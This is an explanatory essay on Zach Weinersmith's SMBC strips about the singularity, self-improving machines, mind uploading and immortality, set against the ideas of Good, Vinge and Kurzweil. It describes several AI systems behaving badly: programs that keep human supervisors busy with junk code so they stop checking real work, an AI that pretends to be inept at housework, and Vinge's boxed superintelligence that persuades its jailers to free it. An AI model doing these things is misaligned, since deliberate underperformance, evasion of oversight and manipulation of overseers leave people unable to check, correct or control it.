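# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on the technological singularity, mind uploading and transhumanism

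## The comic and the claims it jokes about

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a webcomic by the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, who posts a new strip almost every day. He began it in college in January 2002 as a three-panel strip about the love lives and studies of a few students. That September he switched to self-contained jokes, and the comic has had no fixed cast or running story since. The Lambiek comics encyclopedia's entry, *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal by Zach Weiner* (his surname before marriage), describes a mix of one-panel and multi-panel cartoons, and some strips run to ten panels or more.

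SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach* lists the comic's recurring figures as threatening computers and robots, invading aliens, superheroes, and gods and demons, including the biblical God. It also notes that the strips often deflate human self-importance, with people talking to an AI, an alien or God and learning something unwelcome about their place in the universe. The three play much the same role, since each is a mind that knows more than the human. Many other strips are thought experiments in which Weinersmith pushes a whimsical notion well past the point of sense. Both habits suit predictions about superhuman machines, which forecast such a mind by extending a trend a very long way.

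A complete strip has three parts: the main panels, a line of hovertext that appears when a reader holds the cursor over the drawing, and a bonus panel, which fans call the "votey", that opens with a red button underneath. In the strip *Age*, transcribed on the SMBC Wiki, a volunteer reference site, the joke is milder without the hovertext and bonus panel. The main panels give an optimist's, a pessimist's and an opportunist's response to the complaint that people treat middle-aged women as invisible. The opportunist is a grandmother on a throne of gold bars who walks into banks and takes what she likes because nobody sees her. In the hovertext, a first-person speaker says that on hearing of any murder they assume one of these women did it. In the bonus panel, the grandmother offers nuclear codes.

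Old strips need care because both extras are younger than the comic. SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* dates the first hovertext to a redesign in March 2015, when it only repeated the strip's title. The bonus panel began as a reward for readers who voted for SMBC in online popularity polls. In a June 2006 note on SMBC (2006), Weinersmith called the current "votey comic" inadequate, posted a new one and thanked readers for making the comic number one. Later that year, according to the SMBC Wiki, the reward became rejected ideas and sketches, and soon afterwards a drawing of what happened after the day's comic. The red button replaced the vote in 2008. In 2015 and 2016, Weinersmith drew hundreds of bonus panels for strips from 2002 to 2008, often to make fun of their quality, so the panel under an early robot joke may be his comment from a decade later. Some recent strips also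 carry another strip's bonus panel by mistake, which may explain a panel that makes no sense.

### Runaway intelligence

The oldest claim behind these jokes comes from a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, whose central passage is quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

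In Good's argument, an AI improves its own design, so that each version is better at making the next. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Good's reasoning gives grounds for thinking that the loop could start, but it does not establish how far the loop would run. If each machine adds half as much ability as the one before it added, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than 2, so ability levels off. If instead the gains stay the same size while each redesign takes half as long as the last, then, on paper, an unlimited number of redesigns fits into twice the time that the first one took. A believer and a sceptic can accept every step of Good's argument and still disagree about which of these cases the real process would resemble.

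Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, treated the intelligence explosion as a coming historical event. He called it the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Vinge described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The physicist John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered a greater-than-human mind essential to the singularity, and he saw four ways to get one: a computer that becomes aware, a large network that becomes aware along with its users, an interface so close that the user counts as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain.

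Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The second period has not yet ended. He was deliberately less exact about what would follow, because he held that science fiction writers already faced "an opaque wall across the future". (He had even heard comic book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once technology had made marvels commonplace.) He offered analogies instead, few of them comforting. Good's machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Locking it up would also fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led them to open the door. Vinge worried less about speed than about the kind of mind involved. A dog's mind run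 very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, and he suspected that a similar gap would separate people from a strongly superhuman mind.

He acknowledged that it might not happen at all. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than usually estimated, or if engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware performance would level off and no machine would ever wake up.

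Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher, is more optimistic and sets out a timetable. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the best-known version, in which by 2029 an AI will do everything that any human can do, and by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil's most recent book on the subject, keeps both dates but changes some of the predictions attached to them. It ties 2029 to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people exchanging text with it cannot tell it from a human. He first made that forecast in 1999. He adds that a machine able to pass will have to hide much of its ability, because an instant correct answer to any mathematical problem would give it away. For 2045, the book predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" through virtual neurons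 in the cloud, so the billion-fold figure should not be taken as his current estimate.

A billion does, however, fall out of the arithmetic behind the date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation in the 2005 book of that name:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. A year's new hardware then performs at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
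- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶.

If spending stayed at $10¹² a year, the new hardware of the mid-2040s would perform 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the total for humanity. The prices behind this calculation are better supported than its use of computations per second to measure intelligence. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. The two figures agree, since thirteen and a half such doublings take eighteen years. But anyone who doubts that more operations make a cleverer mind can accept the prices and still reject the date. Kurzweil's record of predictions is also disputed. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates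 are much lower.

Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" for rather different prospects. In Vinge's version, humans are to the new minds as animals are to us, while in Kurzweil's, humans become the new minds. Both say the change is beyond our present understanding, but Kurzweil expects people to become intelligent enough to keep up with it. In the last of his six stages of cosmic history, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. A singularity joke can therefore be about machines crushing people or about machines flattering them, and the two kinds have different targets.

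Both prospects are still being discussed. In December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*. Altman also wanted limits on the speed and extent of recursive self-improvement, because he was not very confident that it would go well for people.

### Uploading and transhumanism

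Mind uploading means copying the information in a brain into a computer that then runs as that person's mind. It assumes that a mind is a pattern of information that a machine can run as well as living tissue can. Vinge described a 1992 workshop whose participants generally accepted that minds could exist outside biology but disagreed about the hardware needed. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Copying also leaves the original where it was, a problem that better hardware would not solve. Jon Lebkowsky raised this problem in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online conversation that the two novelists held with him, Ted Newcomb and other readers. He objected that the original person would not persist even in a faithful copy.

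Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and low intelligence. Uploading is one of its hopes, and some transhumanists expect the singularity to bring about the rest, though a person can favour longer lives and better brains without expecting a singularity. Kurzweil holds all of these views. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports Kurzweil's forecast that medicine will soon reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which science adds at least a year of healthy life for every year a person lives. Gefen found that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced.

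There is a philosophical objection as well as a medical one. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil calls expanding how we think "the definition of humans". In the same piece, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough changes the person who remains may not be you, so people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. Schneider is writing about gradual enhancement, which leaves no original alongside the changed person. Her worry is therefore harder to dismiss than the one about copies, and harder to show in a comic.

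### The rapture of the nerds

"Rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for the singularity that likens it to the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. The phrase is usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* quotes "the Rapture for nerds" from a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and Shalizi's review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, has the same wording. By 2007, "for" had become "of" in The American Interest's *humanity 2 0*, which credits MacLeod with "the rapture of the nerds".

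It is doubtful that MacLeod invented the phrase. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* says that he used it first. But Stross, in the conversation with Doctorow and colleagues, recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, and could not remember where. This account is second-hand, and Stross joked that he usually met MacLeod in pubs. Still, Stross knew MacLeod, and his recollection conflicts with the credit everyone else gives him. It is safest to say that the 1998 novel made the phrase known and that someone else may have coined it.

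The people who made the phrase "rapture of the nerds" famous were less hostile than it sounds. In MacLeod's novel the nerds turn out to be right, since they achieve transcendence and are conscious afterwards. Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012, and Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt". Stross said that going up to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool", and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". He was harsher in *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and argued that the story of the singularity depends on a miracle at several points. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, also connects the movement to religion. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he traces it to aspirations that people before the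 Enlightenment could express only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practice. A strip that compares uploading to heaven may therefore be sneering, or may only be pointing out a resemblance that some believers accept.

### The evidence

Nobody has a reliable transcript of the whole comic. AIPT's *Science Cartoonist Series* (2015) put the archive at over 3,000 strips in October 2015, and a strip a day since then would bring it above 7,000. The strips are images, so searching them depends on transcripts. The SMBC Wiki has a page for each comic, but most pages lack a proper explanation. Where no volunteer has transcribed a strip, a bot has, with "a lot of errors" by the site's own account. Searching these transcripts for "singularity" or "upload" will also miss strips that joke about the ideas without using those words. Any survey of the subject is therefore a sample,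 probably skewed towards the most explicit strips.

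## Jokes about runaway progress and self-improving machines

### Tools that work on tools

Weinersmith's most compact picture of recursive self-improvement has four steps and does not mention AI. *A Short History of Tool Use*, number 2460 in the comic's archive, begins with a person applying a wrench to a rock. Next, a person applies a chain of interlinked wrenches to a tower, and after that to their own head. In the last step, the chain of wrenches forms a loop. The strip dates from about 13 December 2011. (Weinersmith posts roughly one strip a day, so a strip of known date gives approximate dates for its neighbours, and SMBC Wiki's *2011-12-10* is the page for number 2457.)

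The joke starts from a claim few people would dispute, that people use tools to make better tools. At first, people use tools to change the world directly. Then they use tools to work other tools, which lets one person build something enormous. In the third step, people use tools on themselves, which is roughly what transhumanists propose. In the fourth, every wrench turns another wrench and the last turns the first, much as the machine in Good's argument is both the designer and the thing designed. By repeating one ordinary action, Weinersmith ends the history of tool use with tools that have no obvious user, since the loop has no free end for anyone to hold.

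The strip's implications for self-improving AI are less clear. On one reading, it makes the intelligence explosion look less miraculous, as just the next item in a series that began with a rock. But the wrenches form a closed ring and grip only each other, so the strip could equally be a joke about technology that serves only technology. The drawing also can't show whether each turn of the loop adds more or less than the last. A message on the red button, "Reddit is somewhere between 2 and 3," deflates the whole scheme by placing the discussion site between building towers and tampering with one's own head.

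Three months earlier, Weinersmith had told a story about the same idea. In the strip transcribed in SMBC Wiki's *2011-09-08*, people write a program that writes new programs. They still check its work and notice that whole sections do nothing. The smarter they make the program, the more of its output is gibberish, which they call junk code. They soon spend most of their time clearing out the junk and never check the parts that matter, yet the software works better. The narrators eventually realize that human meddling had been lowering the quality of the code. They had told the robots to make the highest quality code, so the robots "routed around humans" by producing junk to keep them occupied.

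The narrators decide not to tell programmers that their profession is "human day care", because they could not bear to learn it. By the end, no human has programmed anything in decades. As proof, the comic invites readers to compare programmers' conversation with the output of spambots. Its example is "I use pylibmc to talk to memcached from django", which is a normal thing for a programmer to say. The bonus panel adds that the comic is a lie.

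For Good, the safety of his machine depended on its being docile. These robots are docile in that they do exactly what people told them to do, but people still lose control because the instruction covered the quality of the code and not whether anyone understood it. Weinersmith's twist is that the loss is comfortable, since there is no revolt and the supervisors stay busy supervising. He never disputes that programs could become better than people at programming, because the joke depends on it. He is laughing at the programmers, who think they are in charge because they are busy.

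Both strips were speculation in 2011. By November 2026 people were arguing about how far AI was already improving itself, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sets out the two sides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it did in mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. By contrast, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI automates only short stretches of the research process, and that each gain in ability should bring a smaller increase in speed. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated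 but find that every further unit of it costs more. None of them denies that AI now helps to build AI, but they disagree about the size of successive gains, a question Good's argument left open in 1965.

### Answering everything, and extending the curve

Believers in the intelligence explosion usually want it for the discoveries it would bring. Weinersmith imagines such discoveries in strip 1969 (14 August 2010), transcribed in SMBC Wiki's *2010-08-14*. A Dr. Demaine creates an algorithm that solves all mathematical theorems. Physics is solved soon afterwards, revealing that inside protons are quarks, inside quarks are strings, and inside strings is God, who tells you to go away in stronger words. Engineering, chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychiatry follow. Their answers are, in order, that P does not equal NP, that cold fusion will never work, that the red queen hypothesis (that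 species must keep evolving just to hold their place) is right, that consciousness is an illusion, and that your mother never loved you.

Once science is finished, the algorithm starts answering rhetorical questions. It confirms Edgar Allan Poe's suspicion that life is a dream within a dream, says that we are not going to give 110 per cent tonight, and names Scruffles as the cute kitty. Finally, it answers the half-formed questions of stoned philosophy undergraduates. Demaine, who now has an answer to everything, suffers an existential crisis and quotes Goethe's Faust, the scholar who has studied every subject and stands "no wiser than before". The main strip ends with the objection that Faust "didn't correct for longevity or touchable holograms". In the bonus panel, an alternate version of the quotation replaces Faust's lore with prostitutes.

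Weinersmith doesn't dispute the premise that enough intelligence would answer every question, but he attacks the assumption that the answers would make people better off. Several answers are bad news. Others take a question so literally that they miss what the speaker wanted, which in the case of the kitty was not information at all. A solemn version of the strip would have stopped at Faust, with the lesson that knowledge is not wisdom. The holograms complicate that lesson by suggesting that wisdom may not matter much when the by-products of all that science are so enjoyable.

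The list also contains a technical joke, whether or not Weinersmith intended it. "P does not equal NP" means, roughly, that for some problems it is easy to check an answer but no fast method always finds one. Finding proofs of a given length is a problem of this kind. If the algorithm's result is correct, no algorithm can quickly find the proofs of all theorems, so Demaine's must sometimes be very slow.

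Forecasts of a singularity rest on trends as well as on arguments about intelligence, and comic number 2398, from about October 2011, is about naively extrapolating exponential trends. Two quantities that both start at 1 can illustrate the mistake. The first doubles every year and reaches 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after ten years. The second grows almost as fast at first, but slows as it nears a ceiling of 1,000. Its value after t years is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ), which traces an S-shaped curve.

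| Year | Doubling every year | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

After five years the two differ by about 3 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide, but after twenty years one is a thousand times the other. The first five years would have been practically the same with a ceiling of a million, so a forecaster cannot tell from the early figures where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

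This bears on the hardware step of Kurzweil's argument, which projects the price of computing to 2045. In his 2005 figures, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is about thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or one every five months or so. For the years since 2005, he reports one doubling every sixteen months. At that rate, computing power per dollar would double about ten times in thirteen years, growing somewhat less than a thousandfold. A sceptic therefore does not need to argue that growth will slow, because growth at the reported pace would fall short of the 2005 forecast by a factor of a million.

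Kurzweil has an answer to both difficulties. In the 2005 book he accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one slows down. Computing passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and by his account the price of a computation kept falling through all five. He also expects the pace to rise, because each generation of technology helps to build the next. This is the same loop as the one with the wrenches, except that people are still involved. The history is a fair reason to doubt that the end of one kind of chip must end the trend. It is weaker as a forecast, because the trend continues only if a successor arrives every time, roughly on schedule.

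It is also unsafe to assume that a trend is about to flatten. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoids are S-shaped curves) agrees that all exponential trends eventually flatten, but points out that they need not do so when somebody happens to analyse them. Its main example is a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's graph of AI capabilities in early 2026 and projected the likely path, which the next model released did not follow. The post recommends studying the process that generates a trend, as an epidemiologist forecasts an outbreak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Number 2398 makes fun of people who extend a line without studying that process, and the joke applies equally to people who predict without studying it that the line will bend.

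### Plenty, danger and the ordinary

Other strips are about the world the curve leads to. One from January 2010 dealt openly with the singularity. The opening post of *Comic about the Singularity*, a reader discussion from the time, complained that Weinersmith had clearly not read the right essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on life after the singularity. The complaint makes most sense if the strip joked about what people would do afterwards, which would mean Weinersmith was already taking the singularity for granted.

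Three strips start from the promise that technology will bring post-scarcity, a condition in which machines produce so much that nobody has to go without, and show societies that fail to reach it. They are number 2072 (late November 2010), the closing joke of number 2116 (January 2011) and number 2305 (July 2011). This is a different objection from the one about curves, and in some ways a more awkward one for Kurzweil. A reader can accept every doubling he predicts in computations per dollar and still ask who will own the machines. If robots do all the work, a person who owns no robots has nothing to sell, and total output could rise a thousandfold while that person's income fell to zero.

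Number 2138, from about the end of January 2011, portrays the dangers of technology growing more severe as technology advances. It keeps the upward curve but applies it to harm. Expected deaths can rise even though people also get better at preventing accidents. If accidents become half as common with each generation but the typical accident becomes ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths rises fivefold every generation, and a society can learn only from the accidents it survives. Weinersmith is hardly mocking people who worry about the singularity here, and Vinge could have used the strip as an illustration.

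He would have liked number 2144 less. Published about a week later, it presents the future as a time of increasing normality, which inverts Vinge's central claim that change will become too strange to foresee. The joke has some truth in it, because people quickly get used to marvels. But it does not quite work as an objection to Vinge, who was describing the view from before the event. A world can be impossible to predict and still feel ordinary to those who grow up in it. The joke is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's version, which depends on people experiencing the change as a transformation.

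### Machines that are already here

By 2026 Weinersmith could assume that his readers had used the machines he was joking about. The strip of 12 June plays on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are good at some things people find hard, such as mathematics, but struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. Number 2204, from about April 2011, had also touched on the paradox. The usual explanation is that household chores are more complicated than they look. In a comment on *More on Moravec's Paradox* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Drew Gibson explains Weinersmith's alternative, which is that AI is like a man who pretends to be useless at housework so that his partner will stop asking. A man in the strip makes an innocent-sounding remark, and a woman immediately sees what it implies because she has met the trick before. The hovertext says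 that "all those inept AI laundry-folding videos became hilarious" after this realisation. Another commenter told the AI to stop pretending, since it had managed protein folding when it wanted to.

This strip is close to the junk-code strip of 2011. In both, the machines are more capable than they appear, and people misread the evidence. The robots of 2011 took over the skilled work and invented chores to keep humans happy, whereas the AI of 2026 leaves humans with chores that really need doing. In the earlier strip, Weinersmith challenges a prediction about programs that write programs. In the later one, he challenges the reassurance that machines which cannot fold a shirt have a long way to go. If the machines are failing on purpose, their failures are not reassuring. Even if they are not, a machine's poor performance does not always show what it could do.

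Language Log's *Linguistics PhD oral exam?* (2026) reproduces a strip from July 2026 and connects it with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. The hovertext is a complaint about something that, whenever you yell at it, "acknowledges your suffering and tries to hug you". In mid-2011, number 2286 had portrayed a process that aimed at almost, but not exactly, what would be good for people. The hovertext describes the same kind of error on a domestic scale, since affection is a reasonable thing to ask of a machine but this one offers it when it is least welcome.

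The hovertext of two other recent strips jokes about grovelling to machines that take over. In SMBC's *Paradox* (2026), posted on 27 September, the speaker claims to have "been siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us". In *Wants* (Weinersmith, 2026), posted on 4 August, the speaker assures a robot overlord that they do "not have a fetish for robot overlords", a twist on the stock joke that one, for one, welcomes one's new overlords. The humour comes from how quickly a person would change sides and how unconvincing they sound. Neither line casts doubt on whether the machines could win.

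Two more hovertext jokes are about what apocalypse and automation mean for people's work. The hovertext of SMBC's *Philosophy* (2026), posted on 17 March with an AI tag, says that every apocalypse is good for philosophers but "this one is best for language analysis". In the hovertext of SMBC's *Future* (2026), posted on 21 October, Weinersmith wonders "how long until each of these can be one-shotted", slang for getting an AI to complete a task from a single request. In 2011 he needed a whole strip to lead readers from a program that writes programs to people with nothing left to program, but by 2026 he could joke about machines doing the work in one line of slang and expect readers to understand it.

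## Jokes about uploading minds, living forever and machine heavens

### The copy and the original

Mind uploading would let people join the machines instead of being left behind by them. Weinersmith's comic 2186, from about mid-March 2011, is about uploading a brain, and readers took its central metaphor as an argument against doing so. The reader who posted it for discussion suspected that the metaphor was faulty. The debate that followed was mostly about what happens to the person who is scanned.

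If the scan were perfect, the upload would have all the original's memories and habits and would answer any question the same way. Most of these readers assumed that the upload would be conscious, which is a separate question, but they disagreed about whether it would be the same person. The answer seems to depend on how the copying is done.

If the scan is harmless, the original walks out while the upload wakes in a computer. They cannot both be the person who came in, because then they would be the same person as each other, and within a minute they have had different experiences. The one with the old body has the better claim to be that person. One reader still saw no strong argument against uploading here, reasoning that people would gladly give a partner or a relative an endless happy life, so they ought to be delighted to give one to an exact copy of themselves. That is a good reason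 to make the upload, but it gives somebody hoping to escape death no reason to expect to be the upload.

If the scan destroys the brain, it is easier to say that the person has moved, because no original remains. But the upload is the same either way, so anyone who called it a mere copy while the original was alive has to explain how killing the original turned it into that person. Perhaps identity passes to the best successor available, and a living brain ranks above an upload. In that case, whether you wake up in the computer depends on whether your original body is destroyed. One reader nevertheless preferred a destructive scan, so that there would never be a moment of doubt about who "me" was, though it would remove the doubt mainly because the original, who is best placed to raise it, would be gone.

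The third method replaces the brain gradually. A computer simulates a small clump of neurons, and once the patient is satisfied that the simulation behaves like the original, a surgeon connects it and removes the clump. The surgeon repeats this, with the patient awake, until the whole mind is running on the machine. Enthusiasts call this a Moravec transfer, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. No single step looks fatal, but something could still be lost over the whole series, just as plucking hairs one at a time eventually makes a person bald even though no single hair seems to make the difference. And if the surgeon kept the removed clumps and reassembled them, there would again be two people with a claim to be the patient.

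A gentler variant keeps the brain intact and adds an artificial part to it. If the artificial part grew to a thousand times the capacity of the biological part, the brain's eventual death would remove only about 0.1 per cent of the whole. That is comforting if capacity is what makes a person, but much less so if the person was only ever the biological part.

Readers wondered who would pay extra for the gradual method if a cheap scan gave the same result, and one professed materialist admitted that they would. This is awkward for a materialist because both methods could produce identical machines. Someone who trusts only the gradual method must believe that how a mind got into a computer matters as well as the result.

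### Sleep, gaps and missing memories

Several replies compared uploading with sleep. One reader said that every objection they could find to the break in consciousness applied equally to a night's sleep. SelfAwarePatterns, a blog about science and philosophy, made the same comparison when discussing "So, how long do we live?", a November 2014 SMBC strip about an alien and a human. The blogger had never understood why the break between original and upload would be worse than a nap. The blogger had also wondered whether some young children fight sleep to exhaustion because they feel a primal fear that their current consciousness will end, though fear of missing something was a more likely explanation. The strip's bonus panel left readers unsure whether a thousand years had passed or the alien was playing a trick.

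A commenter on the blog objected that most of the brain's activity continues during sleep, whereas uploading would stop it completely. The blogger replied that general anaesthesia shuts down far more of it than sleep does. Another commenter argued that the worry about gaps would apply to waking life too, because no neuron does any meaningful work within a short enough interval. *Substrate Independence 101*, published by IEET, an institute that publishes on emerging technologies, argues that even moving a mind from one computer to another would be equivalent to brain death, because the parts of the mind would stop interacting during the move.

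The comparison with sleep is a good answer to the worry about gaps in consciousness, but it doesn't address the worry about duplicates, because sleep doesn't create a second copy of the sleeper.

A more thorough reply was that survival depends on whether the information that makes you who you are persists in some conscious mind, not on continuity. A person can die through dementia without any break in continuity, and can survive brain surgery under anaesthetic despite one. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the copy is "really you". This answers the worry for all three methods, because the information survives each of them, and a harmless scan leaves two copies of it.

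The view is hard to accept when somebody proposes to kill the original right after a harmless scan. No new memories would have formed, so almost no information would be lost. One reader asked whether it would also be all right to kill everyone on Earth, given that they all exist elsewhere in the multiverse. The answer was that a person can value copies in other worlds and still care about this one, which is the only one we can affect. That is a fair reply about the Earth, but it doesn't help the original in the scanning room, whose copy is in this world.

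Uploads would also be hard to test in practice. One reader imagined running quality control at a company called Upload, Inc. and could not think of tests that would show an upload was close enough to its original to prevent lawsuits. Fooling your friends would not be enough, because a gifted impersonator might do that without becoming you.

Weinersmith also raises a cruder doubt, about how much information a mind contains. In strip 5108, from about early 2019 and transcribed by the SMBC Wiki, someone remarks that sending a whole consciousness must take a lot of bandwidth. The reply is that it usually doesn't, because most human lives compress very well. Geniuses and adventurers take forever to copy, but they are rare. The service has "losslessly" removed 10 per cent of this customer's experience by substituting a generic marker for "worrying about imagined medical problems", and it compares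 compressing the rest to converting the French flag to a GIF. The customer asks to go to Disneyland Mars now, and the bonus panel makes this conditional on seven years of servitude.

The flag is well chosen because it has only three plain stripes, so a file needs to record little more than their colours and widths. Lossless compression means that the original can be rebuilt exactly, so a generic marker can replace the customer's bouts of worry only if they were all the same. Either the company is lying about its service or the customer had the same worry thousands of times, and the second possibility is the insult. Weinersmith accepts here that a person is information that a machine can send, but he makes fun of the customer's assumption that there must be a great deal of it.

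Deleting memories also raises the question of who suffered if a person does not remember something that definitely happened to them. Weinersmith had used this question in number 2705, from about August 2012. One reader answered that the past self is as real as the present one. Another pointed out that if forgetting made suffering unimportant, nothing would matter, since everyone dies and the dead remember nothing. The question is serious for destructive uploading because a company could scan people painfully and leave the last few minutes out of the file, so that the uploaded people would not remember the pain and would have no complaints.

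People might well use the technology without settling any of this. A reader of the upload strip recalled John Varley's science fiction, in which people store snapshots of their brains and load them into cloned bodies after a death. The characters behave as though they were immortal, but when they stop to think, they agree that whoever dies is dead and that the clone doesn't change this. The reader found this a convincing forecast because people have never been good at being consistent.

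### Living forever

About two days before the upload strip, in number 2184, Weinersmith tried to counter a standard objection to immortality, that undying elders would rule for ever. Longer lives would indeed slow turnover. If an institution has 100 seats held for life, an average tenure of 30 years opens about three seats a year. With an average of 300 years, one seat opens about every three years, and several generations may wait for it.

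Transhumanists usually reply that the trouble comes from long tenure, not long life. Ten-year terms would open ten seats a year however long people lived. Lives have already grown much longer, and nobody suggests shortening them to speed up promotion. The reply works for offices but less well for money, which has no term limits. At 3 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $4,400 in fifty years and about $7 million in three hundred. Families can already keep fortunes together for generations, but death tends to split estates and gives governments a chance to tax them. A society of immortals would need some replacement for that, and the very rich, who would have to agree to it, would be reluctant.

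Number 2299, from about early July 2011, contains an argument for the opposite position, sometimes called mortalism, the view that people should accept death. Mortalists commonly argue that a life needs an end to have any shape or urgency, or that an endless life would become unbearably dull. Weinersmith had touched on dullness about ten days earlier in number 2289, which is about whether fun can run out.

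A mind with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so if it lives for ever it must eventually return to one it has been in before. But this is no practical threat. Just 300 on-off switches can be set in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, and a machine that tried a billion settings a second for the present age of the universe would have got through almost none of them. These numbers don't help the transhumanist much, because people get bored long before anything repeats exactly. A stronger reply is that people who tire of life after several centuries could choose to end it then, and that their possible boredom is a poor reason for everyone to die within the first. The argument that people need death to give them urgency is also weak, since most of the deadlines that get people to finish things are far closer than death.

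In June 2014, the blogger SelfAwarePatterns responded to another SMBC strip with a different way to accept death, under the heading "We're constantly dying". New parts of us come into being all the time, the blogger wrote, and the child that each adult once was died long ago. The blogger finds that this soothes the fear of death. The same idea could equally serve as an argument for uploading, because if growing up already replaces one person with another, a copy that preserves every memory is a fairly modest change. But it cannot support the hope that one particular person will live forever.

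Weinersmith takes different sides in this debate and seems to choose whichever assumption suits the joke. In number 2041, from about October 2010, human lifespans grow exponentially, but in number 2236, about six months later, they never change. In number 1752, from January 2010, he also speculated about how people began to accept death.

### Heaven in the cloud

The strip that brings uploading closest to religion is a January 2016 comic about robots, transcribed in SMBC Wiki's *Robot-heaven*. A child asks whether there is a robot heaven, and the mother replies, "Absolutely!" She explains that the software of the robot's mind is an abstract pattern that many physical objects can hold. This robot has one instance of it plus a small number of memories, which are stored on a distant server. When the robot breaks down, the memories remain in the cloud "in a state of timeless existence" until,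 perhaps, it is reborn somewhere else. The mother calls this "a pragmatism so exquisite that it verges on the sacred". The impressed child asks whether there is a people heaven, and the mother laughs. The hovertext reads "We're just meatbags, sweetie!", and the bonus panel adds that it would be such a nightmare.

The robot gets an immortal soul, an afterlife and reincarnation, all through ordinary computing. Weinersmith's twist is that the religious story is true of the robot but false of its owners. The mother's account also closely matches the information view of uploading, and it exposes a gap in that view. Until the robot is reborn, its memories are stored on a server but are not in any conscious mind, so robot heaven is only a backup.

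SelfAwarePatterns' *SMBC* (2016) drew a hopeful conclusion from the strip. If humans are organic machines, something like robot heaven might eventually work for them, and "We might someday build heaven." The blogger added that if a heaven is already waiting for us, it may well work in a similar way. This interpretation assumes the mother is laughing at the limits of present technology. The word "meatbags" is compatible with that reading, since the robot's advantage is that somebody designed it with a copy of its software stored elsewhere. No such copy exists for a human, so an uploader would have to read the pattern out of the brain.

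Critics and defenders of uploading each accuse the other of believing in souls. A critic quoted in The New Atlantis says that people who hope to transfer a mind treat it as "the functional equivalent of a soul", even though they call themselves materialists. Part of the evidence is that Moravec, like everyone else, writes of "my brain" and "my body", as if they belonged to a separate owner who could be moved. Hauskeller's 2012 paper *My Brain, My Mind, and I* also questions the philosophical assumptions behind the promise of "digital immortality". On the other side, *Killed by bad philosophy* imagines people in 2110 asking why their grandparents refused to have their brains preserved. The grandchildren conclude that the science was clear and that the dead "simply could not really accept" that they were physical machines.

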